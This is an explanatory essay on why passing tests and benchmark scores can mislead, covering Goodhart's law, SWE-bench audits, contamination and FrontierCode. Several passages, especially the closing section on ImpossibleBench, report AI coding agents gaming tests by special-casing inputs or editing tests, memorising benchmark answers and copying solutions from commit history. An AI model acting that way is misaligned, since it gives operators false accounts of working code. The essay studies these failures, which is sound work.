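# When passing tests is not what operators want: proxy measures, and turning reported defects into lasting checks

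## What a passing test shows, and what an operator wants to know

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers collect these tests in a test suite, which a machine reruns after every change, and the suite shows green when every test passes. Companies that build AI systems do something similar when they run a system on a set of tasks and score the results. People then use the results to decide whether to release a program, merge a change or pick one model over another, and those decisions affect others.

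Those people can be unhappy while the suite is green. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *StatePortal*, gathered 11 defects that people had reported and developers had since repaired: six in JupyterLab, a notebook program for data work that runs in the browser, three in the game engine Luanti and two in OpenRA, an engine for strategy games. A person could see these faults on the screen while the software went on running. For each one, the researchers took the repair back out to recreate the faulty version. Every test on record for the issue passed on the repaired program, and every one passed on the faulty program as well. (The researchers admitted only defects with this property to their study, so the 11 cases show that it happens and leave open how often.)

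An *operator* is anyone who relies on a system's work and is affected by the result, including the users who report defects and the maintainers who look after the code. A machine can seldom compute what an operator wants, so a team computes something close to it, called a *proxy measure*, such as the share of tests passed, a benchmark score or the rate of thumbs-up clicks. A *check* is any automated test that returns a verdict, from a short unit test of one function to a long exercise that a language model grades. The *grader* is the code, model or person that decides whether an output passes. An *evaluation*, or eval, is a set of tasks with grading rules for scoring an AI system.

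"Harness" can mean two different programs. An *evaluation harness* runs the tasks, records what happened and computes the scores. An *agent harness* runs a language model's tools, keeps its history and shows results to a person. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and its agent harness together, so a bad score can come from either.

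It can also come from the grader. A *false accept* is a "pass" for work that does not do what the operator wants, as with the 11 defects above. A *false reject* is a "fail" for work that does. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found, among other faults, that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score was 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a move to a less restrictive agent harness, so not all of that jump is grading error. In another case, the same model failed a task because it used a loophole in an airline's booking policy to get the customer a better result than the grading rules allowed for. Whether that was a false reject is debatable, because the customer and the airline are both operators, and the airline may well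 prefer the grader's verdict.

### Inputs, expected answers and surroundings

A passing test shows only that one version of a program gave the expected output, for the chosen inputs, on the machine where it ran. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that any wider conclusion depends on the behaviours the suite covers, the validity of its expected outcomes and the execution environment. Any one of these can fail to match the operator's goal even when the other two are sound.

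Tests use only a sample of the possible inputs. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and its tests may use five. Teams often measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but this is of limited help because a test can run a changed line without checking its result.

Somebody then has to decide which output is right. Researchers call this the test oracle problem. The expected answer may come from a written requirement, a reviewer's judgement, a reference solution or the existing program. Wu and colleagues warn that answers copied from the existing program can preserve the fault that needs fixing. A reference solution includes incidental choices, such as the exact wording of an error message, and a test that requires them rejects good work that differs. Sometimes the grading contradicts the request. METR, an organisation that measures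 how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks in its benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

Human judgement does not settle every case either. In one of the studies under audit, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches (proposed code changes). Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for 118 of the patches.

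A test result can depend on the machine, the versions of other software and the harness that runs the test. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes a benchmark task on which eight coding agents passed every test but the evaluation harness still recorded a failure. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the fault. Errors can also make results look better than they should. In early research on automatic repair, one setup for repairing PHP let the patched interpreter help judge its own tests. Anthropic also saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the code history left by earlier attempts.

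### Goodhart's law

These errors matter more because they tend to grow once people select or train for a high score. This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that any steady pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", meaning once someone tries to use the pattern for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the first reference to Goodhart's law. According to *Goodhart's law*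 (2018), an encyclopedia entry in his own voice reposted by a blog on central banking, he meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation behind it. Two decades later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law the wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

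The remedy depends on why the measure fails, which the slogan leaves out. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score. A team that tries forty versions of a program on a noisy benchmark and ships the top scorer ships some luck along with it. An invented calculation gives an idea of how much. Let each version's score S be its true value V plus noise N, where value and noise are independent and follow the same bell curve. One version scores 2 points above the average. Value and noise have an equal claim to those 2 points, so the best guess assigns 1 to each, and the version's expected value is only 1 above the average. More generally, for a score s points above the mean, the expected value lies above its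 own mean by

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

so a noisier measure calls for a heavier discount. Searching harder widens the gap. If value and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 versions will on average score about 2.2 above the mean and be worth 1.1. The best of 100 will score about 3.5 and be worth 1.8.

This is the mild case, because the top scorer is still the best choice and only its lead is overstated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, calls this the easiest form to beat, because ordinary Bayesian correction works. Testing the top scorer on a second set of tests that played no part in the selection also gives an unbiased estimate of its performance. But the problem is mild because of the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves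 that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. When such errors are common enough, pushing the score higher stops helping the goal or even harms it. A grader with a bug that gives full marks to an empty answer makes errors of that size.

The *extremal* variant appears when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Short patches may well break less when people write them, but the shortest of ten thousand machine-made patches may be one that deletes the feature. Teams find this harder to foresee than plain noise because all their earlier observations came from the ordinary range.

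In the *causal* variant, intervening on the measure breaks its link to the goal. Projects with many tests may have fewer bugs because careful teams write many tests, and a manager who orders another 500 tests doesn't make the team more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from machine learning. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to score answers may learn to give longer ones higher scores, and selecting answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

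The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. For example, developers whose bonus depends on the number of closed bug reports can close reports without fixing anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this variant because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, but it warns that later models might be able to.

### How much a pass is worth

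The same pressure changes the error rates of pass-or-fail checks. In another invented case, 600 of 1,000 patches are right, and the tests accept 98% of the right patches and 30% of the wrong ones. Then somebody optimises against the tests, for example by having an agent retry until they pass or by training a model on test results. The share of right patches stays at 60%, but the wrong patches now fit the tests better, so the share of them that the tests accept rises from 30% to 60%.

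| | Right patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | All that pass | Chance that a passing patch is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 588 | 120 | 708 | 83% |
| After optimisation | 588 | 240 | 828 | 71% |

Anyone watching the pass rate sees an improvement of 12 points, although not one more patch is right.

In this example, 30% of wrong patches pass the tests, while 17% of passing patches are wrong before optimisation. The second figure depends heavily on how many of the candidate patches were right to begin with. If only 1% were right, about 3% of the patches that passed the original tests would be right. Wu and colleagues cite a similar real case, a collection of 1,988 patches from the automatic repair tool PraPR. All had passed their tests, but only 83 were labelled "correct".

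They also report an experiment similar to the invented case. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, supplied patches for 449 tasks, and a separate tool generated tests for them. Of the 229 Claude patches that passed the generated tests, 50 failed the benchmark's own tests, which the system had not seen. After the system revised its patches against the generated tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those failed the unseen tests. The failure share therefore rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude, and it rose from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. Passing the generated tests had become a somewhat less reliable guide to passing the unseen ones, though these shifts are far smaller than the invented one. The revision also increased the number of patches that passed both sets of tests, by eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o.

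The obvious remedy is to add tests. If the set of patches stays the same and each patch must pass every test, extra tests can only reduce the number accepted, so the number of wrong patches accepted falls or stays the same. But extra tests can also reject correct patches. In a study of 638 patches for Java bugs, generated tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches labeled "wrong" and 16 of the 257 labeled "right". Inspection showed that ten of those 16 were mislabeled and the other six were false alarms.

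Teams can at least measure both error rates if they have reference labels to compare against. Peng and colleagues did this for their own grader, a model that judges screenshots. On 200 samples, it had a false-accept rate of 3.39% and a false-reject rate of 4.88%. The reference labels came from other models, so these rates measure agreement between models and would not reflect a mistake that all the models share.

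### Before the fix and after it

A test that has never failed gives little reason to trust its passes, so programmers who repair a defect run the new test both before and after the fix. A *fail-to-pass* test fails before the fix and passes after it. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times, and it checks that the fix hasn't changed behaviour it should leave alone.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for coding models on this distinction. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change. They kept only candidates that installed and ran and had at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning one that failed without the rest of the change and passed with it. That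 left 2,294 tasks. A model gets the text of the issue and the old code, and its patch counts as a success if all the tests for that task pass. Besides the fail-to-pass tests, the median task has 51 tests that check whether earlier functions still work.

There are fewer fail-to-pass tests. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more, so in the other 60% a single test is the only check that a patch does everything the person who reported the issue wanted. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark also runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. Some patches that pass those tests fail the project's other tests.

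The test has to fail before the fix for the right reason. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a paper on building such benchmarks automatically, includes a case where an import error crashed the test program while it was collecting its tests, so none of them ran. After the fix, all 21 ran and passed. A script that checked only overall success or failure would have recorded a change from fail to pass, even though no test had examined the old behaviour. Even a proper fail-to-pass test may cover just one example of the fault, or may require a name or message that only the original fix happens to use.

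A *regression check* is one that a team keeps to show that a fixed defect has not come back, or that working behaviour still works. After a defect is repaired, its fail-to-pass test becomes a pass-to-pass test for every later change. Anthropic treats evaluations similarly. Tasks that an agent mostly fails at first belong to a capability eval, where a low score is normal. Once the agent does them reliably, they can move to a regression eval, where the pass rate should stay close to 100% and a decline means something has broken.

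If the program is deterministic and the environment has not changed, a pass on such a check means only that one recorded input still gives one recorded result, but this is useful because a developer who accidentally undoes the repair finds out at the next run. JupyterLab, Luanti and OpenRA had no such protection for the 11 defects in *StatePortal*, so every test still passed when the researchers removed each repair.

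A passing test does not show that similar inputs work, so a test of one malformed username may not catch a failure on another. The expected result recorded in the test may also not be what operators want, because their needs may have changed or the person who recorded it may have been wrong from the start. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single pass does not guarantee the same result on the same input later.

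## SWE-bench: patches that pass the tests and patches that maintainers accept

SWE-bench takes its tasks and hidden tests from pull requests that maintainers have already merged, so nobody has to write new ones for the benchmark. But the developers who wrote the tests were checking a particular patch they could see, and they could ask each other about anything the issue left unclear. A model attempting the task can't see that patch or ask the developers questions.

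In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They looked for vague descriptions, tests that could reject a correct fix, and tests that might fail because of the operating system or Python version. The 500 tasks that passed this review were the standard measure of progress in AI coding for about 18 months.

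Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, built a harder successor called SWE-bench Pro. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 are public. When an issue was too vague, Scale's experts kept the task and expanded its description with requirements and the interfaces that the new code should have. The tasks are also bigger. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) calculated in *SWE-PROOF* that the average Python task in Pro involves changing 146 lines in nine functions, compared with 14 lines in two functions for Verified.

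Before language models wrote patches, researchers were already concerned about machine-written patches that passed their tests but were wrong. Early repair programs such as GenProg generated many variants of a faulty program and kept one that passed the tests. Researchers call such a patch *plausible*, and call it *correct* only if it also does what the software is supposed to do. Wu and colleagues describe how large the gap between the two can be. In 2015 Qi and colleagues reran archived patches from this early work. Some had passed without producing the right output, because the test harness checked only a weak substitute for it, and others had passed but broke parts of the program. Long and Rinard examined two later systems, SPR and Prophet, and found that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching more candidates could even reduce the number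 of correct repairs, because a system that accepted an early plausible patch had more chances to stop at a wrong one. Smith and colleagues found that patches by novice human programmers also overfit to the tests.

### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The original developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests from the original fixes, and passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. The researchers then read 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

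Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had gaps in their documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. One of the four did not implement the core function correctly, which is the kind of fault the tests were meant to catch. The 11 patches that failed the tests had problems with documentation, formatting and test coverage about as often as the four that passed. The researchers could therefore infer little about these qualities from a pass, though four patches is a very small sample.

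The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the average time for the original work. By that estimate, the agent had done most of the job. But the reviewers did not maintain either project, and METR notes that both projects have very high standards, which many software teams do not share.

METR ran a larger study with maintainers in March 2026. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. Five models had written the 296 patches, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude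 Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, mixed in with the models' patches. All 47 had been merged into the project years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this shortfall as noise in human review and divides the models' merge rates by 0.68 to correct for it. In a hypothetical example, if a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and maintainers would merge 24 of those patches, the raw gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives about 35%, which narrows the gap to about 25 points.

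The real figures are close to this. On average, the test pass rate was 24.2 points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7 points) and 34.9 points higher than the raw merge rate. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that passed.

The gap is solid, but its size depends on an uncertain adjustment. With only 47 human patches, sampling error alone means the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the published error margin doesn't include this uncertainty. In the invented example, the gap would be 16 points at the low end of that range and 30 at the high end. A maintainer may also have recognised some of the old patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse by comparison.

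Maintainers' objections to minor details don't seem to explain the whole gap between their verdicts and the test results. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When the researchers counted every model patch that reached 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

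The maintainers recorded whether each rejected patch failed to fix the issue, broke other code or had poor code quality, and the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly by replacing patches that failed the tests with patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

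How much these reasons matter depends on the operator. A user who reported a bug and the project's maintainer both need a patch that fixes it. The user can accept clumsy code, but the maintainer may not want it if they have to change that code next year.

Under Goodhart's law, we would expect the gap to widen as companies compete on the benchmark. The study found some sign of this, as pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. But among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than pass rates. METR reasonably calls this weak evidence.

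Conditions in the study also differed from ordinary work. The models had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers had no *continuous integration*, the automatic checks that a project runs on each proposed change, so they had to judge by reading. But they ignored any lack of new tests, which made things easier for the models. METR claims that someone who reads a 60% score as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is. It does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems.

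### Patches that behave differently from the original fix

Maintainers find faults in a patch by reading it. Another method is to search for an input on which it fails. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 Verified tasks, and its patches passed the tests on 425 (85.0%). Language models acting as auditors then wrote new tests for each passing patch. A new test counted against a patch only if the patch failed it and the original human fix passed it. The auditors overturned 134 patches this way, leaving 291 (58.2% of all tasks).

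The headline figure of 26.8% is the difference between those two percentages, so it is a share of all 500 tasks. The paper describes it as a share of the passing patches, but that share is 31.5% (134 of 425).

An overturned patch may still be correct, because the original fix may do things that nobody asked for. An earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, used a similar comparison. According to Wu and colleagues, 260 of its 877 passing patches differed suspiciously in behaviour from the original fix. People examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. So an unknown share of the 31.5% consists of disagreements about behaviour that the issue didn't specify. The auditors may also have missed faults, since they could only report the inputs they thought of.

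A proof can cover every input, so Ma and colleagues produced a *formal specification* for each task, an exact mathematical statement of what the new code must do. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch one. A computer can then check a proof that the code meets this requirement for all possible sets of points, whereas a test would try only a few. The proof applies to a translation of the fix into a language the checker can process, so people still have to trust that the translation matches the Python code.

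When Opus 4.8 received the correct specification along with the issue, its pass rate on the ordinary hidden tests rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Less than half of this gain came from learning which functions to change. When the model had to write its own specification first, its pass rate did not improve. In a separate trial, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed described part of the required behaviour correctly and left the rest unspecified. Code proved correct against such a specification can still be wrong in the unspecified parts, just as code that passes incomplete tests can be wrong in the untested parts.

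### Tests that reject good patches

By early 2026, scores on Verified had almost stopped rising. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable solver.

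In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict, meaning that they enforced a detail of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. In one task, a user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, had asked for its diagram generator to read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions that name. If a patch produces correct diagrams but calls its function something else, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

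In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests were too broad because they checked behaviour that the description doesn't mention. One task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$. The task describes one fault, which is that the function doesn't return the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$, as in $x^5 \equiv 289 \pmod{17}$, where $289 = 17^2$. But the original pull request also fixed two other faults, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks had assorted problems.

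Tests can also check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. The audit was unlikely to find many of these, because it included only tasks that o3 kept failing. Such tests are hard to strengthen without making them too strict. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests for Verified. Its researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because these depended on details specific to the original fix. The revised tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed before.

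A single test can be too lenient in one way and too strict in another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, asked coding agents to write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on about 82,600 patches that the benchmarks' own tests had already labelled right or wrong. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if its settings listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid fail-to-pass test, but it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message for an empty list, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

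Across all tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the right ones. They reproduced the issue and classified every patch correctly on 9.21% of the tasks, and no other agent did better. The "right" and "wrong" labels come from the official tests, so they include those tests' mistakes.

OpenAI's audit of Verified, which found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, including tests that rejected valid patches, seems to contradict the maintainer study. METR also showed its maintainers 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark's tests. It found a valid patch among them for only one issue, or 3.7%.

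Most of the difference comes from how OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it audited. It looked only at tasks that its model kept failing. Tests that reject correct patches cause repeated failures, so they were bound to be common in that group. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether they had rejected one that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. The maintainers turned down most of the patches that passed, so they would probably have turned down many of the failed ones on quality alone. The one-in-27 figure also comes from a small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%.

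Flawed tests distort a benchmark more as models improve. A model that scores 30% on Verified fails 350 tasks, and at most 82 of those have flawed tests. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, so flawed tests could account for most of its failures. Above that score, further gains may mainly reflect a model getting better at meeting requirements it could not have known. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 75 tasks in the trial by Ma and colleagues, so it must have passed at least seven of the 82, perhaps by guessing well, following the project's habits or remembering the answers.

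### Models that have seen the answers

*Contamination* means that a model was trained on the benchmark's tasks or solutions. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its issues, fixes and tests are all public, and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a setting of this name had appeared in about Django 4.1. The test would have rejected a correct patch from a solver without that memory. Contamination let GPT-5.2 avoid this false reject, so its pass is weak evidence of skill.

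To see how far this went, the company used GPT-5 to test three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had access to the original fix and could try different approaches over 15 turns for each task. A second model checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. For some tasks, all three models reproduced parts of the original fix or the task description exactly. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method and reproduced a code comment word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to the way Django checks usernames.

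This shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published examples rather than rates, so nobody can say how many points memorization added to a score. Contamination also needs a different remedy from bad tests. Wu and colleagues point out that a new task can still have inadequate tests, and that a model may already have seen the solution to a task whose tests are excellent.

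In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

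This filter examined the tests and the models' attempts instead of starting from the tasks that one model kept failing, and this time thin tests turned up as well. The engineers named them as the most common problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The other faults were overly strict tests and descriptions that misled the solver or omitted something the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, where the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two. Evidently, even with Scale's longer descriptions, some tests still didn't match what the task asked for. People looked closely only at the flagged tasks, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed.

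The best score on these tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes came from broken ones. Thin tests could explain about 69 of these. For the rest, a model had to meet a requirement that was wrong, hidden or needlessly exact, by guessing, remembering or finding the answer. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the project's commit history.

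### What companies report instead

Companies kept publishing scores on the old benchmarks for a while, with warnings attached. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) collects several examples from the spring of 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it published a score on Pro with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic included a similar footnote when it launched Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies also reported results on their own private tests. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for the previous model, but did not disclose what the test contains or who checked it.

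A private test is harder to contaminate, but outsiders can't tell whether its grading is better than that of Verified or Pro. Ganhotra proposes publishing every score with an audit trail that shows what reviewers removed, what hidden requirements the tests assume, how the company checked for leaks, and how the model does on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's two audits would not meet this standard either, because the company did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers cannot recalculate old scores without the broken tasks.

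By autumn the headline tests had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, features Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. In November the company reported results for GPT-6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on that test at about a fifth of the cost.

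SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench deal with hidden requirements in opposite ways. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a faster version of part of a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions say which functions to leave out, what the hidden tests will compare and how large the speed-up must be, so a solver who fails has little reason to complain about the tests. But operators rarely write such detailed instructions, and a model that needs them may do badly with a two-line bug report.

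FrontierCode keeps the request short and is meant to improve the grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the first version in June (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the conditions under which they would merge a solution, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some conditions are blockers, and a patch that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of all the conditions it meets, including those for style and readability.

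Several of the grading methods address faults that the audits found in SWE-bench. A language model adapts the tests to the names a patch uses, so that a patch isn't rejected over the name of a function. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which applies the fail-to-pass rule to the agent's work. Each task's author checks for thin tests by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately lazy solution, and for overly strict tests by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. Cognition says this process gives the benchmark an 81% lower false-accept rate than SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere, the same announcement gives 81% as the reduction in all wrong verdicts, so it is unclear which the figure measures.

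It is debatable whether these conditions always match what an operator wants. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails because a warning's lines would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A maintainer has good reason to care about this.

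Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version on 27 October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version also adds conditions for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request does not mention. The highest scores at its release were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Merging is evidently a fallible measure too, because reviewers kept finding edge cases that the merged code missed. Partly for this reason, the reference solution in 80% of the tasks now differs from the pull request that the project originally merged. In one case an agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

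FrontierCode comes closest to repeating the maintainer study with newer models, but it can't replace that study. Maintainers wrote the conditions in advance, and software and language models apply them, so no maintainer has to review the patch and decide whether to accept it. The score also combines behaviour and quality into one number, so it doesn't show how many patches work correctly but fail for other reasons. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them as engineers audited Verified and Pro.

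Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of METR's review. The newest model it covered, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The share of passing patches from late-2026 models that maintainers would merge is unknown.

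## Coding agents that satisfy the tests instead of the request

A coding agent in everyday programming can usually see the tests that will grade it, unlike a model attempting a SWE-bench task. It reads and runs the tests, changes the code, and runs them again, often until they all pass.

Companies train coding models in much the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the share of tests passed, two attempts with the same test results earn the same reward, even if one works and the other only recognises the test inputs. On a hard task, a trick may be the only way the model finds to score highly, and training then strengthens the trick. An instruction like "make the tests pass" can have a similar effect without any training, because it states the measure but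 not the goal. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It is close to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, since the system under test adapts to the check.

Suppose an operator asks for a function that counts words, and one test wrongly expects three words in "hello world". An agent can *special-case* the test by returning three for that phrase and counting correctly everywhere else. It can also edit the test, or mistake the error for a requirement and write a general rule that gives three, such as counting the space as a word. All three changes make the tests pass, and locking the test file prevents only the edit. Someone who reads the code will probably notice the special case, but the invented rule looks like ordinary work until they compare it with the request.

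### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Scores on ordinary tests make it hard to tell whether an agent solved the task or gamed the tests. To avoid this problem, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by having a language model alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written request. In the *one-off* version of a task, one expected value is wrong. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

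The benchmark includes both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, learning after each attempt which tests had failed. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers kept an altered test only if the original human fix and the unrepaired code both failed it.

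GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

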